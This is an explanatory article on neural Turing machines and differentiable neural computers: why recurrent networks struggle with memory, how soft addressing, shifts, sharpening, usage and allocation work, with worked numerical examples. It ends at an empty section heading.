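# Slot-based external memory for neural networks: neural Turing machines, differentiable neural computers, and why they are hard to train

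## Why attach a memory table to a recurrent network

A slot-based external memory is a table of numbers that a neural network reads from and writes to while it processes its input. Each row, called a slot, holds one vector of fixed width. The network learns from examples, by gradient descent, what to store in which slot and when to read it back. Most work on the subject starts from two designs by Google DeepMind. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the neural Turing machine (NTM), and *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) presented its successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC). Both designs respond to a weakness in how ordinary recurrent networks remember.

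### The hidden state as the only memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with a vector that it carried over from the step before, the hidden state. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

$$x_t = W_{rec}\,\sigma(x_{t-1}) + W_{in}\,u_t + b$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the input, and $\sigma$ is a squashing function applied to each entry separately. Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the bias $b$, which stay the same at every step. So when the network reaches the hundredth word, anything it retains about the first must be in $x_{99}$, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers that are all recomputed at every step. No part of that list is reserved for a particular fact. In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes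 (2014) argued that such a memory is too small and not compartmentalised enough to hold facts accurately, and that recurrent networks have trouble even repeating a sequence they have just read.

A longer state vector lets a recurrent network store more, but if the network is fully connected, the number of recurrent weights grows with the square of the vector's length. The matrix $W_{rec}$ has one weight for every pair of units, so 100 units need 10,000 recurrent weights and 1,000 units need a million, all of which have to be trained. If each unit feeds back only into itself, the network needs one recurrent weight per unit, but the units can no longer exchange information through the recurrence.

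### Training through time

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by unrolling it into a deep feedforward network, with one copy of the original network for each time step and the same weights in every copy. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the error from the output back through the copies. Several researchers derived the method independently, and according to *Reservoir Computing* (2025), Paul Werbos popularised it in 1990.

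The gradient of the error at step $t$ is a sum with one term for each earlier step $k$, and each term measures how the weights, acting at step $k$, affected that error. The error passes back through every step between $t$ and $k$, and each step multiplies it by a factor. In a network with one linear unit and no input, $x_t = w\,x_{t-1}$, that factor is $w$, so over 100 steps the error is multiplied by $w^{100}$, which is about 0.00003 for $w = 0.9$ and about 13,800 for $w = 1.1$. A modest change in one weight can therefore make the gradient too small to learn from or large enough to ruin the weights in a single update. These two problems are called the vanishing gradient and the exploding gradient.

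In a real network the factors are matrices, and the size of the largest eigenvalue of $W_{rec}$ takes the place of $w$. Pascanu and colleagues prove that gradients must vanish if this size is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of $\sigma$ (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid), and can explode only if it is above $1/\gamma$. A simple fix for explosion is to rescale the gradient to a threshold whenever its norm exceeds that threshold. Vanishing is harder to fix. Keeping the eigenvalue small enough to rule out explosion makes any information that enters the state die out exponentially. Larger weights don't reliably help either. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) shows that they push sigmoid units into their flat region, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

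Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's answer was to build units whose factor is exactly 1. Their long short-term memory (LSTM) contains cells that update by addition:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

The cell's new content $s_t$ is its old content $s_{t-1}$ plus a candidate value $g_t$ scaled by an input gate $i_t$ between 0 and 1. Along this path the derivative of $s_t$ with respect to $s_{t-1}$ is 1, so the gradient neither shrinks nor grows over 100 steps. Without gates, the same incoming weight would have to let useful inputs in and keep later, irrelevant ones out, and training would push it in both directions. The input gate makes storage depend on context, and a similar output gate controls when the cell affects the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps this way. Later versions add a forget gate, which multiplies $s_{t-1}$ by a number between 0 and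 1 so that the cell can also be cleared. This form became the standard baseline for sequence tasks.

Long memory is hard to learn even with a well-behaved error signal. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call this further difficulty the curse of memory. Because the same weights act at every step, a state that retains more of its past also accumulates the effect of a weight change over more steps. For $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$ with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, they give the mean squared sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ as $(1+\lambda^2)/(1-\lambda^2)^3$, which is about 264 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 251,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$. Tiny weight changes therefore move the output a great deal, even though $\lambda$ stays below 1 and nothing explodes in the usual sense. LSTMs also soften this effect, because their cells feed back element by element.

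The LSTM does not change how a recurrent network's memory is organized. Each cell has its own weights, the number of weights still grows quadratically with the number of units, and the network has no way to retrieve a stored item by its position or by its similarity to a given pattern.

### Separating storage from computation

A conventional computer has a processor with a fixed set of instructions and a separate memory that can be as large as the budget allows. The NTM and the DNC copy this arrangement. A neural network, the controller, receives the input and emits instructions for reading and writing a memory matrix of $N$ slots of width $W$. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a processor and the matrix to its random-access memory, except that the controller learns its operations by gradient descent.

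Adding slots to the table does not add weights to the network. To look something up by content, for instance, the controller emits a single key of width $W$, and a fixed rule compares that key with every slot, so more slots require more comparisons but no new outputs. The NTM that Graves and colleagues trained to copy sequences had 17,162 parameters with a feedforward controller, and its table of 128 slots of width 20 held 2,560 numbers. A fully connected recurrent network with 2,560 state units would need about 6.5 million recurrent weights. The arithmetic per step still grows with the number of slots, $N$.

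Capacity was only part of the motive for the neural Turing machine in 2014. Computer programs rely on elementary operations, branching and external memory, and Graves and colleagues observed that machine learning had largely neglected the last two. They also took up an objection from the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not bind variables, that is, assign a particular value to a particular role. Anyone who understands "Mary spoke to John" has assigned Mary the role of speaker and John the role of listener, and could do the same with any other pair of names. Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected that a network with a fixed-length input cannot handle structures of varying length, but recurrent networks avoid this problem by reading their input piece by piece. A memory table helps with binding. A procedure such as $f(x, y) = x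 \times y$ has to work for any two values, and it can if it fetches whatever is stored in two given slots. Unlike an entry in a hidden state, a slot has an address, which does not depend on the slot's contents.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning that with the right weights they can simulate any computer program without an external memory table. But the construction packs an unbounded memory into the digits of the activations, so it needs unlimited precision, and the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such weights. In practice, according to *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020), recurrent networks most resemble finite automata, the weakest class of machine in the standard hierarchy. Graves and colleagues also distinguished what is possible in principle from what is simple in practice.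 Their own table is finite as well, so the case for it rests on the empirical question of whether training finds better solutions with the table than without it.

### Why reads and writes are soft

A network trained by gradient descent can't easily read one memory address at a time, as a computer does.

Suppose slot 1 holds the number 2, slot 2 holds the number 6, and the controller gives each slot a score. A hard read returns the content of the slot with the higher score. If slot 1 scores higher, the read returns 2, even when the correct answer is 6. Raising slot 2's score slightly doesn't change the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to that score is zero. It stays zero until the scores tie, where the output jumps to 6 and has no derivative. Gradient descent therefore can't use this error to raise slot 2's score.

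A soft read converts the scores into a weighting, usually with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Say the weighting is 0.7 and 0.3. The read returns the weighted average:

$$r = 0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.2$$

Now a small increase $\delta$ in the score of slot 2 raises the result by $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (6-2)\,\delta = 0.84\,\delta$. Since the answer should have been higher, training uses this derivative to shift the weighting towards slot 2. Training can also correct the earlier step that wrote the number in slot 1, because raising that number by $\delta$ raises the result by $0.7\,\delta$.

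A soft read that blends two slots can return a value, such as 3.2, that is in neither slot. A soft write with the same weighting changes both slots, one more than the other. Graves and colleagues call these operations "blurry", and many of the mechanisms in the NTM and the DNC are there to limit the blur by concentrating each weighting on a few slots. A soft memory also accesses every slot at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the table is large.

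### Earlier networks with a separate store

Researchers had connected recurrent networks to external memories more than twenty years before the NTM. They used a stack, a memory in which items are added (pushed) and removed (popped) only at the top. They chose it because formal language theory shows that a stack lets a finite automaton check whether arbitrarily deep parentheses balance, which it cannot do alone. Around 1990 Giles, Sun and colleagues, in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, trained a network with three state units and an external stack on this problem. After 20 passes over fifty strings of up to eight symbols, the network correctly classified all strings of up to 20 symbols.

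Researchers who attached stacks to recurrent networks had already met the problem of discrete choices, and they solved it by making the stack continuous. *Learning Context-free Grammars* (Das, Giles and Sun, 1992) gives a worked example. The stack holds 0.4 of the symbol a on top of 0.5 of b and 0.8 of c. The network pushes 0.6 of a c, then pops 0.9, which removes the new c and 0.3 of the a. A read returns everything down to a depth of 1.0, so it yields 0.1 of a, 0.5 of b and 0.4 of c. During training, the pushes and pops approach whole units. Afterwards, Das and colleagues rounded the activations to extract a discrete machine that handles strings of any length.

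Das and colleagues reported results on small grammars, and their network learned some of the languages only with hints that marked where an illegal string had gone wrong. They also had to approximate the gradient through the stack. A stack reading depends on the whole history of pushes and pops, but they kept only the effect of the latest one. The network can also read only the top of a stack, so it must discard the items above a lower one to reach it, whereas a table lets it read any slot.

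Weston and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group published Memory Networks in October 2014, just before the NTM. The model has a large table, and the basic version puts each sentence of a text into the next empty slot and never revises it. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the model scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match, "Joe left the milk". It then searches again with that sentence added to the query, finds that Joe had travelled to the office, and answers "office". Because both picks use a hard maximum, Weston and colleagues needed training data that labelled the relevant sentences. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the maximum with a softmax so that they could train on questions and answers alone, though accuracy was somewhat lower than with the fully labelled version. In both models a fixed rule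 writes to memory and the network learns what to read. The NTM and the DNC also learn to write, so they can overwrite a slot when a fact changes. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory in agents built on language models, begins its history of neural memory with these four designs.

### Four recurring tasks

Experiments on slot memories return to the same few tests, all with data that a short program generates.

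- Copy: the network reads a sequence of random binary vectors and an end marker, then has to output the sequence with no further input.
- Repeat copy: the network also receives a number, and has to output the sequence that many times and then signal that it has finished. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, use a similar name for a different test, in which the network copies several sequences one after another and must reuse slots because together they exceed the table.
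- Associative recall: the network reads a list of items, each a short run of binary vectors, then sees one of them again and has to output the item that followed it.
- bAbI: a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues published in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Each pairs short stories from a simulated world ("John is in the playground. John picked up the football.") with questions such as "Where is the football?", and the DNC paper counts a task as failed when the error exceeds 5%.

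## How the neural Turing machine reads, writes and addresses slots

An NTM goes through the same cycle for every element of its input. The controller takes in the new element and the vectors that the read heads fetched on the previous step, and it outputs a short list of numbers for each head. Fixed formulas turn each list into a weighting over the slots. Each write head uses its weighting to change the table, and each read head uses its weighting to fetch a new vector. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) describes the network as reading and writing everywhere, "just to different extents". Training adjusts the controller's weights but not the formulas that connect it to the table, which have no trainable parameters.

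### What the controller emits

In symbols, the controller computes

$$h_t = f(x_t,\ r_{t-1},\ h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $r_{t-1}$ holds the vectors that the read heads fetched on the previous step, and $h_{t-1}$ is the controller's own previous state. A feedforward controller has no state of its own and drops the last term. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, join $x_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ end to end and feed them in as one longer vector.

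A linear layer then maps $h_t$ to the outputs for each head. The addressing formulas require these outputs to stay within certain ranges, so each one passes through a squashing function. Collier and Beel use the functions below, as do Faria and Candido Junior (2026) in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*.

| Output | Size | Range | Function | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key $k_t$ | $W$ | −1 to 1 | tanh | the pattern to look for |
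| key strength $\beta_t$ | 1 | above 0 | softplus | how far the best match dominates |
| interpolation gate $g_t$ | 1 | 0 to 1 | sigmoid | new lookup or previous position |
| shift distribution $s_t$ | 3 | sums to 1 | softmax | move back, stay or move forward |
| sharpening exponent $\gamma_t$ | 1 | above 1 | 1 + softplus | how strongly to undo blur |
| erase vector $e_t$ (write heads) | $W$ | 0 to 1 | sigmoid | which entries to clear |
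| add vector $a_t$ (write heads) | $W$ | −1 to 1 | tanh | what to store |

Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, turns any number into a positive one. With slots of width 20 and three possible shifts, a read head needs 26 numbers per step and a write head needs 66. These counts don't depend on the number of slots, so Faria and Candido Junior could train NTMs with 96 slots and test the same networks with 256. Collier and Beel point out that the 2014 paper left several choices open, including the squashing functions and the initial contents of the table, and that these choices strongly affect whether an NTM learns.

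### From key to weighting

Each head computes its weighting in four stages. It starts by comparing its key with every slot. Graves and colleagues used the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$K[k_t, M(i)] = \frac{k_t \cdot M(i)}{\|k_t\|\ \|M(i)\|}$$

Here $M(i)$ is the current content of slot $i$. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, and their lengths make no difference. A softmax turns the similarities into a weighting, after the key strength has multiplied each of them:

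$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M(j)])}$$

If three slots have similarities to the key of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, a key strength of 1 gives them weights of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, so a read returns a mixture of all three. A key strength of 10 gives the best match a weight of 0.98.

The softmax needs the key strength as a multiplier because a cosine can't exceed 1. In a table of 128 slots where one slot matches the key perfectly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0, the matching slot gets a weight of 0.02 at key strength 1, 0.54 at 5 and 0.99 at 10. Larger tables need a higher key strength for the same concentration, and the key strength also affects the gradients that train the lookup.

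Graves and colleagues note that the key only has to approximate part of a slot's stored vector for the read to return the stored vector itself.

In the second stage the interpolation gate mixes the result of the lookup with the weighting that the same head used on the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

The head uses only the key when the gate is 1 and only its previous position when the gate is 0. Values in between are allowed but rarely useful. For example, if the head was on slot 5, the key matches slot 9 and the gate is 0.5, each slot gets half the weight and a read returns the average of two unrelated vectors.

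The third stage moves the weighting along the table. The shift distribution $s_t$ gives a weight to each permitted move, usually −1, 0 and +1, and every slot collects weight from its neighbours accordingly:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

This is a circular convolution, so the index $i-j$ wraps around and a head that moves forward from the last slot lands on the first. If $s_t$ puts all its weight on +1, the weighting moves forward one slot with its shape unchanged. Graves and colleagues also tried having the controller emit a single number for the shift. A value of 6.7 means a shift of 6 with weight 0.3 and a shift of 7 with weight 0.7.

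Finally, the head raises every weight to the power $\gamma_t$ and divides by the total, $Z_t$:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_k \tilde{w}_t(k)^{\gamma_t}$$

An exponent of 1 changes nothing. Higher exponents shrink small weights much more than large ones, which counteracts a side effect of the shifts.

### How shifts blur a weighting

A softmax never outputs an exact 0 or 1, so every soft shift leaks some weight to the wrong slots. Graves and colleagues use the example of a shift distribution of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for moves of −1, 0 and +1. If a head has all its weight on slot 10, applying this shift once leaves 0.8 there and puts 0.1 on each of slots 9 and 11. Applying it again leaves 0.66 on slot 10, with 0.16 on each of slots 9 and 11 and 0.01 on each of slots 8 and 12.

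The spread grows with each application of the shift, which adds $0.1 \times (-1)^2 + 0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.2$ to the variance of the head's position. After 20 steps the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 slots. Slot 10 then has a weight of about 0.2, and four fifths of what a read returns comes from other slots. A head that should advance one slot per step also falls behind. If the controller puts 0.8 on +1 and 0.2 on 0 at every step, the centre of the weighting moves only 16 slots in 20 steps.

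Sharpening reverses most of the blurring if it happens early. After one application of the 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 shift, an exponent of 2 turns the weights into 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01 before normalisation. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, raises the peak from 0.80 to about 0.97. If the head sharpens after each of the 20 shifts, the peak settles at about 0.96. If it sharpens only once, after the twentieth shift, the peak rises from 0.20 to only 0.29. Slots with equal weights keep equal weights whatever the exponent, so if the interpolation gate has split a head evenly between two slots, sharpening can't make it favour one of them.

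Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, attribute the loss of focus to the fact that a soft shift generally has no inverse. A Turing machine can always undo a head movement, for instance when it pops an item it has just pushed onto a stack. With soft shifts, applying the mirror image of a shift distribution moves the centre of the weighting back but spreads the weighting further, and no other shift distribution can restore the original weighting. Yang and Rush made each head position a point in a continuous space, such as a plane, so that a head moves by adding a vector and returns by subtracting it.

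Faria and Candido Junior built a simplified NTM without content lookup or sharpening, whose steps a graphics processor can compute in parallel. To reduce the leak, they set any shift weight below 0.01 to zero when they run the trained network, and recompute the softmax over the remaining moves. They reason that a tiny shift weight usually stands for a zero that the softmax can't produce. Such weights add up over many steps. With shift weights of 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, a little under half of the weight is left on the starting slot after 100 steps.

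The full NTM keeps the sharpening step but computes it with logarithms, because the formula above can fail in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$. If 128 slots share the weight equally and the exponent is 22, every power equals $2^{-154}$ and rounds to zero, so the normalisation divides zero by zero.

### Writing and reading

Each write has two parts, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the forget gate and the input gate of an LSTM. The write head first erases:

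$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\,e_t]$$

and then adds:

$$M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\,a_t$$

The erase and add steps act on each entry of a slot separately, so a head can replace part of a slot without changing the rest. The erase step sets an entry to zero only if both the slot's weight and the matching entry of $e_t$ are 1, and leaves it unchanged if either is 0.

Suppose an entry holds 1.0 and the controller emits an erase value of 1 and an add value of 0.5 for it. With a weight of 0.9 on the slot, the entry becomes $1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so a tenth of the old value survives. If a neighbouring slot holds −0.8 in the same position and receives a stray weight of 0.05, that entry changes to −0.735, although the write was not meant for it. Over many steps, such small changes corrupt the table's contents, which is another reason to keep weightings concentrated.

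If every entry of the erase vector is 1, the new content is a weighted average of the old content and the add vector, and Olah and Carter describe all NTM writes this way. If the erase vector is near 0, the new values are added to the old ones, so a slot can keep a running tally. Graves and colleagues believe that their network did this in a task where it had to predict the next bit of a sequence from the previous five. Each time the same five bits came up, the network read a particular slot and wrote to it on the following step, and the vectors it added after a one were roughly the opposite of those it added after a zero.

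An NTM with several write heads performs all erasures before any additions. The order of the heads doesn't matter, because erasing multiplies the stored values, and multiplication and addition each give the same result in any order.

A read returns the weighted sum of the slots:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

Each read head produces one such vector. In Faria and Candido Junior's version, the network writes before it reads, so it can read a vector in the same step that it stores it. The network's output at step $t$ is a linear function of $h_t$ and $r_t$. The controller receives $r_t$ only at step $t+1$, so it needs another step to compute a read location that depends on $r_t$.

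### Three addressing modes

The interpolation gate and the shift distribution let a head find a slot in three ways.

- By content alone. The gate is near 1 and the shift is 0, so the head goes to whichever slot best matches its key.
- By content, then a step sideways. The gate is near 1 and the shift is +1 or −1, so the head goes to the neighbour of the matching slot. This lets a head find a block of data by its contents and then pick out an element inside the block.
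- By position alone. The gate is near 0, so the head moves on from wherever it was on the previous step and never looks at what the slots hold.

Graves and colleagues saw a network combine content lookup with a shift to a neighbouring slot on the associative recall task, in which each item was three vectors long. At each marker between items, the network wrote a compressed summary of the item it had just seen into one slot, then stored the next item in the slots after it. When given a query, the network computed the same kind of summary from it, found the matching slot by content, and shifted by one. That put the read head on the first vector of the item to output, and the network read the other two from the slots that followed.

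Content lookup could in principle replace the shifts, since a slot's contents can include its own address. Graves and colleagues kept the shifts because some kinds of generalisation failed without them. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) point out that the distance between consecutive slots is fixed, so shifts can only move a head along the table in a straight line. They gave each slot an extra vector that is learned during training and that the write heads never change. A head can match its key against these vectors to reach slots by location in any order.

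### The program the network learned for copying

The copy task shows how these parts work together. Graves and colleagues trained an NTM on sequences of up to 20 random vectors, then looked at where its heads pointed while it copied a new one. They summarised what they saw as a short program:

1. Move the head to a start slot.
2. For each input vector, write it to the current slot and advance by one slot.
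3. When the end marker arrives, return to the start slot.
4. Read the current slot, output the vector, advance by one slot, and repeat.

Nobody had given the network these steps. Graves and colleagues inferred them from the weightings, and the inference is fairly safe because nearly all the weight was on a single slot at every time step. The focus moved one slot at a time. During output, the read head visited the same slots as the write head had, in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those the write head had added.

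The controller keeps the gate near 0 and the shift near +1 while it writes and reads. To jump back to the start, it needs a gate near 1 and a key that picks out the start slot. Because the input vectors are random, no fixed key could match the first one, so the network must leave something recognisable in the table to jump to. Graves and colleagues found a hint of this in the repeat copy task, where the read head briefly visited one extra slot between two passes through the sequence. They interpreted this as the equivalent of a "goto" statement that sends the head back to the beginning.

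The program does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the network could copy sequences much longer than those it had trained on. Copying fails once the table's 128 slots are full, because the write head wraps around and overwrites the first vectors. Faria and Candido Junior avoided this by giving the table more than twice as many slots as the longest input.

A typical failure of the program is a single slip of the head, which displaces everything that follows because the head finds each slot only by its distance from the previous one. On a sequence of 120 vectors, the network of Graves and colleagues output one vector twice, and every vector after it came out one place late. Such slips are avoidable. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, trained an NTM with the same table and controller size and found a wrong bit in only 36 of 10,000 test sequences of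 length 120, with never more than one wrong bit per sequence.

On other tasks, NTMs learned to rely more on the head's position than on the contents of memory. Deleu and Dureau (2016), in *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, trained an NTM to recognise balanced strings of parentheses. The read head moved one slot in one direction for each opening parenthesis and one slot back for each closing one, so its distance from the start equalled the number of parentheses still open. The network wrote almost nothing to memory and instead used the weighting, which the NTM carries over from step to step, as a counter.

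In the priority sort task of Graves and colleagues, each input vector comes with a number, its priority, and the network has to output the vectors in order of priority. The network seems to have used the priority to choose which slot to write each vector to. The slots it wrote to closely matched a linear function of the priorities, and it then read the memory from one end to the other, so the sorting takes place in the addressing. Olah and Carter remark that the networks "kind of cheat" at sorting.

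### Feedforward and LSTM controllers

Graves and colleagues built each NTM in two versions, one with a feedforward controller and one with an LSTM. They compare the LSTM's hidden state to the registers of a processor, because it lets the controller combine information from several steps without going through the table. A feedforward controller keeps no hidden state between steps, so whatever it needs to carry forward has to be in the slots or, as in Deleu and Dureau's network, in the position of a head. It can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing the same slot at every step. It is also easier to interpret than an LSTM controller, because its memory is visible in the table and the weightings.

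The number of heads limits what a feedforward controller can compute. With one read head it sees one stored vector at a time, so at each step it can only apply a function of a single vector. To compare two stored vectors it needs two read heads. An LSTM controller can hold the first vector in its hidden state while it fetches the second. The configurations that Graves and colleagues used are consistent with this:

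| Task | Feedforward: heads, units, parameters | LSTM: heads, units, parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1, 100, 17,162 | 1, 100, 67,561 |
| Repeat copy | 1, 100, 16,712 | 1, 100, 66,111 |
| Predicting the next bit | 1, 100, 14,656 | 1, 100, 61,749 |
| Associative recall | 4, 256, 146,845 | 1, 100, 70,330 |
| Priority sort | 8, 512, 508,305 | 5, 2 × 100, 269,038 |

On copying and bit prediction, the feedforward version used one head and about a quarter as many parameters as the LSTM version. On associative recall and sorting, which involve relating several stored vectors, it used more heads than the LSTM version and about twice as many parameters. The table lists settings that worked, but Graves and colleagues don't show that smaller ones would have failed. They say only that the feedforward controller needed eight heads for its best performance on sorting, and suggest that this may be because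 it works on one vector at a time.

The two kinds of controller also have different training problems. Gulcehre and colleagues tested both in their modified NTM, using a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, as the recurrent controller. The feedforward controller was harder to train, and they gave it four times as many updates. The recurrent controller learned quickly but could settle into a solution that ignored the table and worked as a plain recurrent network. They added a penalty to the training objective that pushes the read head towards slots the write head has already used.

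The extra effort on the feedforward controller was worthwhile in their bAbI experiments, where that controller averaged 12.8% error against 24.2% for the recurrent controller with the same kind of soft addressing. This fits the idea that a controller with no memory of its own must learn to use the table. But the recurrent controller also quickly overfitted the bAbI training data, which may account for part of the gap. Graves and colleagues used only recurrent controllers for the DNC.

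### What the NTM cannot do with its slots

In the 2016 DNC paper, Graves and colleagues listed three drawbacks of the NTM. All three arise because the NTM stores a sequence in a block of neighbouring slots, which a head fills by moving forward one slot at a time.

The NTM does not prevent two blocks from overlapping. Suppose the network stores a sequence of six vectors from slot 10 onwards and later starts another block at slot 7. The fourth vector of the new block goes into slot 10 and corrupts the first vector of the old sequence. The NTM keeps no record of which slots are in use, so the controller would have to learn to track them. The problem does not arise in a single copy task, because there is only one block.

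An NTM also has no way to free a slot it has written to. The erase vector can set a slot's contents to zero, but this doesn't mark the slot as available or help a write head find it later. On a long input the network therefore runs out of slots, even if it no longer needs most of what it has stored.

The NTM loses the order of its writes whenever the write head jumps, because it records order only by placing consecutive writes in adjacent slots. If the network writes two vectors to slots 3 and 4, jumps by content lookup to slot 40 and writes two more, a read head that moves forward from slot 4 arrives at slot 5 instead of slot 40. The memory holds no record of the jump, so the read head can't recover which write came next.

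## How the differentiable neural computer allocates and frees slots

The DNC keeps two records that the NTM lacks. The first is the usage of each slot, a number between 0 and 1 measuring how occupied it is. The second is the temporal link matrix, an $N$ by $N$ table that records the order in which the network wrote to the slots. With these, the write head can put a new vector in any free slot, and a read head can later visit the slots in the order they were written. The DNC therefore does not need to keep a sequence in neighbouring slots, and it has no shift distribution.

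### One write head and several read heads

A DNC has one write head and $R$ read heads. The write head combines content lookup with allocation, which directs it to unused slots. Each read head combines content lookup with the temporal links, which it can follow forwards or backwards.

Each step follows the same cycle as in the NTM, and the write head changes the table before the read heads read from it.

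At each step, the controller outputs $WR + 3W + 5R + 3$ numbers to control the memory, where $W$ is the slot width and $R$ is the number of read heads. With slots of width 20 and one read head, this is 88 numbers, compared with 92 for an NTM with one read head and one write head. The write head needs a key, an erase vector, a write vector, a key strength, an allocation gate and a write gate. Each read head needs a key, a key strength, a free gate and three read modes, which divide its attention between content lookup and following the links forward or backward.

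Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, describe writing as a series of choices about whether to write at all, whether to use a new slot or one that already holds related information, and whether to free slots when the table is full. They say "choose" is loose language for what the controller learns by comparing its answers with the correct ones. In the formulas, each choice is a gate with a value between 0 and 1.

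The transformer architecture used in current language models needs none of these gates. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) describes it as a DNC with a write-once memory that its heads read only by content.

### How usage rises and falls

Graves and colleagues modelled the DNC's allocation system on the free list, a linked list of available memory addresses that a program updates as it claims and releases memory. The DNC replaces the list with the usage vector $u_t$, which starts at 0 for every slot. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and only the free gates can lower it.

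Each read head $k$ has one free gate $f^k_t$, which applies to whatever that head read on the previous step. The gates and the previous read weightings together give the retention vector:

$$\psi_t(i) = \prod_{k=1}^{R} \left(1 - f^k_t\, w^{r,k}_{t-1}(i)\right)$$

A retention of 1 leaves the usage of slot $i$ unchanged, and a retention of 0 frees the slot completely. Because the free gate multiplies the read weight, a head can free only slots that it has just read. Retention is a product over the read heads, so one head can free a slot even if another head has read it with its free gate at 0.

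The usage update then combines the previous step's write with the retention:

$$u_t(i) = \left(u_{t-1}(i) + w^w_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\,w^w_{t-1}(i)\right)\psi_t(i)$$

The expression in brackets equals $1 - (1 - u)(1 - w)$, so a write with weight $w$ fills a fraction $w$ of the slot's remaining room, and usage never exceeds 1. For example, a write of weight 0.8 takes a slot from usage 0.5 to 0.9, and a second such write takes it to 0.98.

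This calculation does not depend on the slot's contents, so a write that erases a slot and stores nothing new raises its usage as much as any other write.

The network updates usage before it writes, so the write head can reuse a slot one step after a read head has read it.

### From usage to an allocation weighting

To find a place for a new vector, the DNC sorts the slots by usage, lowest first. If $\phi_t(j)$ is the slot in position $j$ of this list, its allocation weight is

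$$a_t(\phi_t(j)) = \left(1 - u_t(\phi_t(j))\right)\prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u_t(\phi_t(i))$$

The emptiest slot gets a share of the allocation weight equal to 1 minus its usage. Each later slot, in order of increasing usage, gets a fraction of the remaining weight equal to 1 minus its own usage.

Suppose three slots have usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The sorted order is slot 2, slot 3, slot 1.

- Slot 2 gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.
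- Slot 3 gets $(1 - 0.5) \times 0.1 = 0.05$.
- Slot 1 gets $(1 - 0.9) \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

The weights add up to 0.955. The missing 0.045 is the product of the three usages, and that part of the write goes nowhere.

Now suppose a read head has just read slot 1 with a weight of 1, the network wrote nothing on that step, and the controller emits a free gate of 0.95. Slot 1's retention is 0.05, so its usage falls from 0.9 to 0.045. Slot 1 moves to the front of the list and gets an allocation weight of 0.955, while slot 2 gets 0.04 and slot 3 gets 0.002.

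A blurred read frees a slot less reliably. If the head had read slot 1 with a weight of only 0.6, the slot's usage would have fallen to 0.39 and slot 2 would have stayed first on the free list. The rest of the read weight would also have lowered the usage of slots that the network may still need.

### Writing to a new slot or updating an old one

The allocation weighting is one of two candidates for the write. The other is a content weighting $c^w_t$, which the write head computes by comparing its key with every slot, as in the NTM. The allocation gate $g^a_t$ mixes the two, and the write gate $g^w_t$ scales the result:

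$$w^w_t = g^w_t\left[g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t\right]$$

When the write gate and the allocation gate are both 1, the network writes to a free slot. When the write gate is 1 and the allocation gate is 0, it writes to the slot that matches the key, which is useful for revising a stored fact. For example, a network that keeps one slot for each person's location could find Mary's slot by content and replace "kitchen" with "garden". If the allocation gate were 0.5, the network would put half the write weight on Mary's slot and half on an empty one, and neither would hold a clean copy of the new location.

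When the write gate is 0, the table does not change, whatever the other instructions are. An NTM head's weights always sum to 1, so its controller can leave the table unchanged only by setting both the erase vector and the add vector to zero.

### Two weak points for gradient descent

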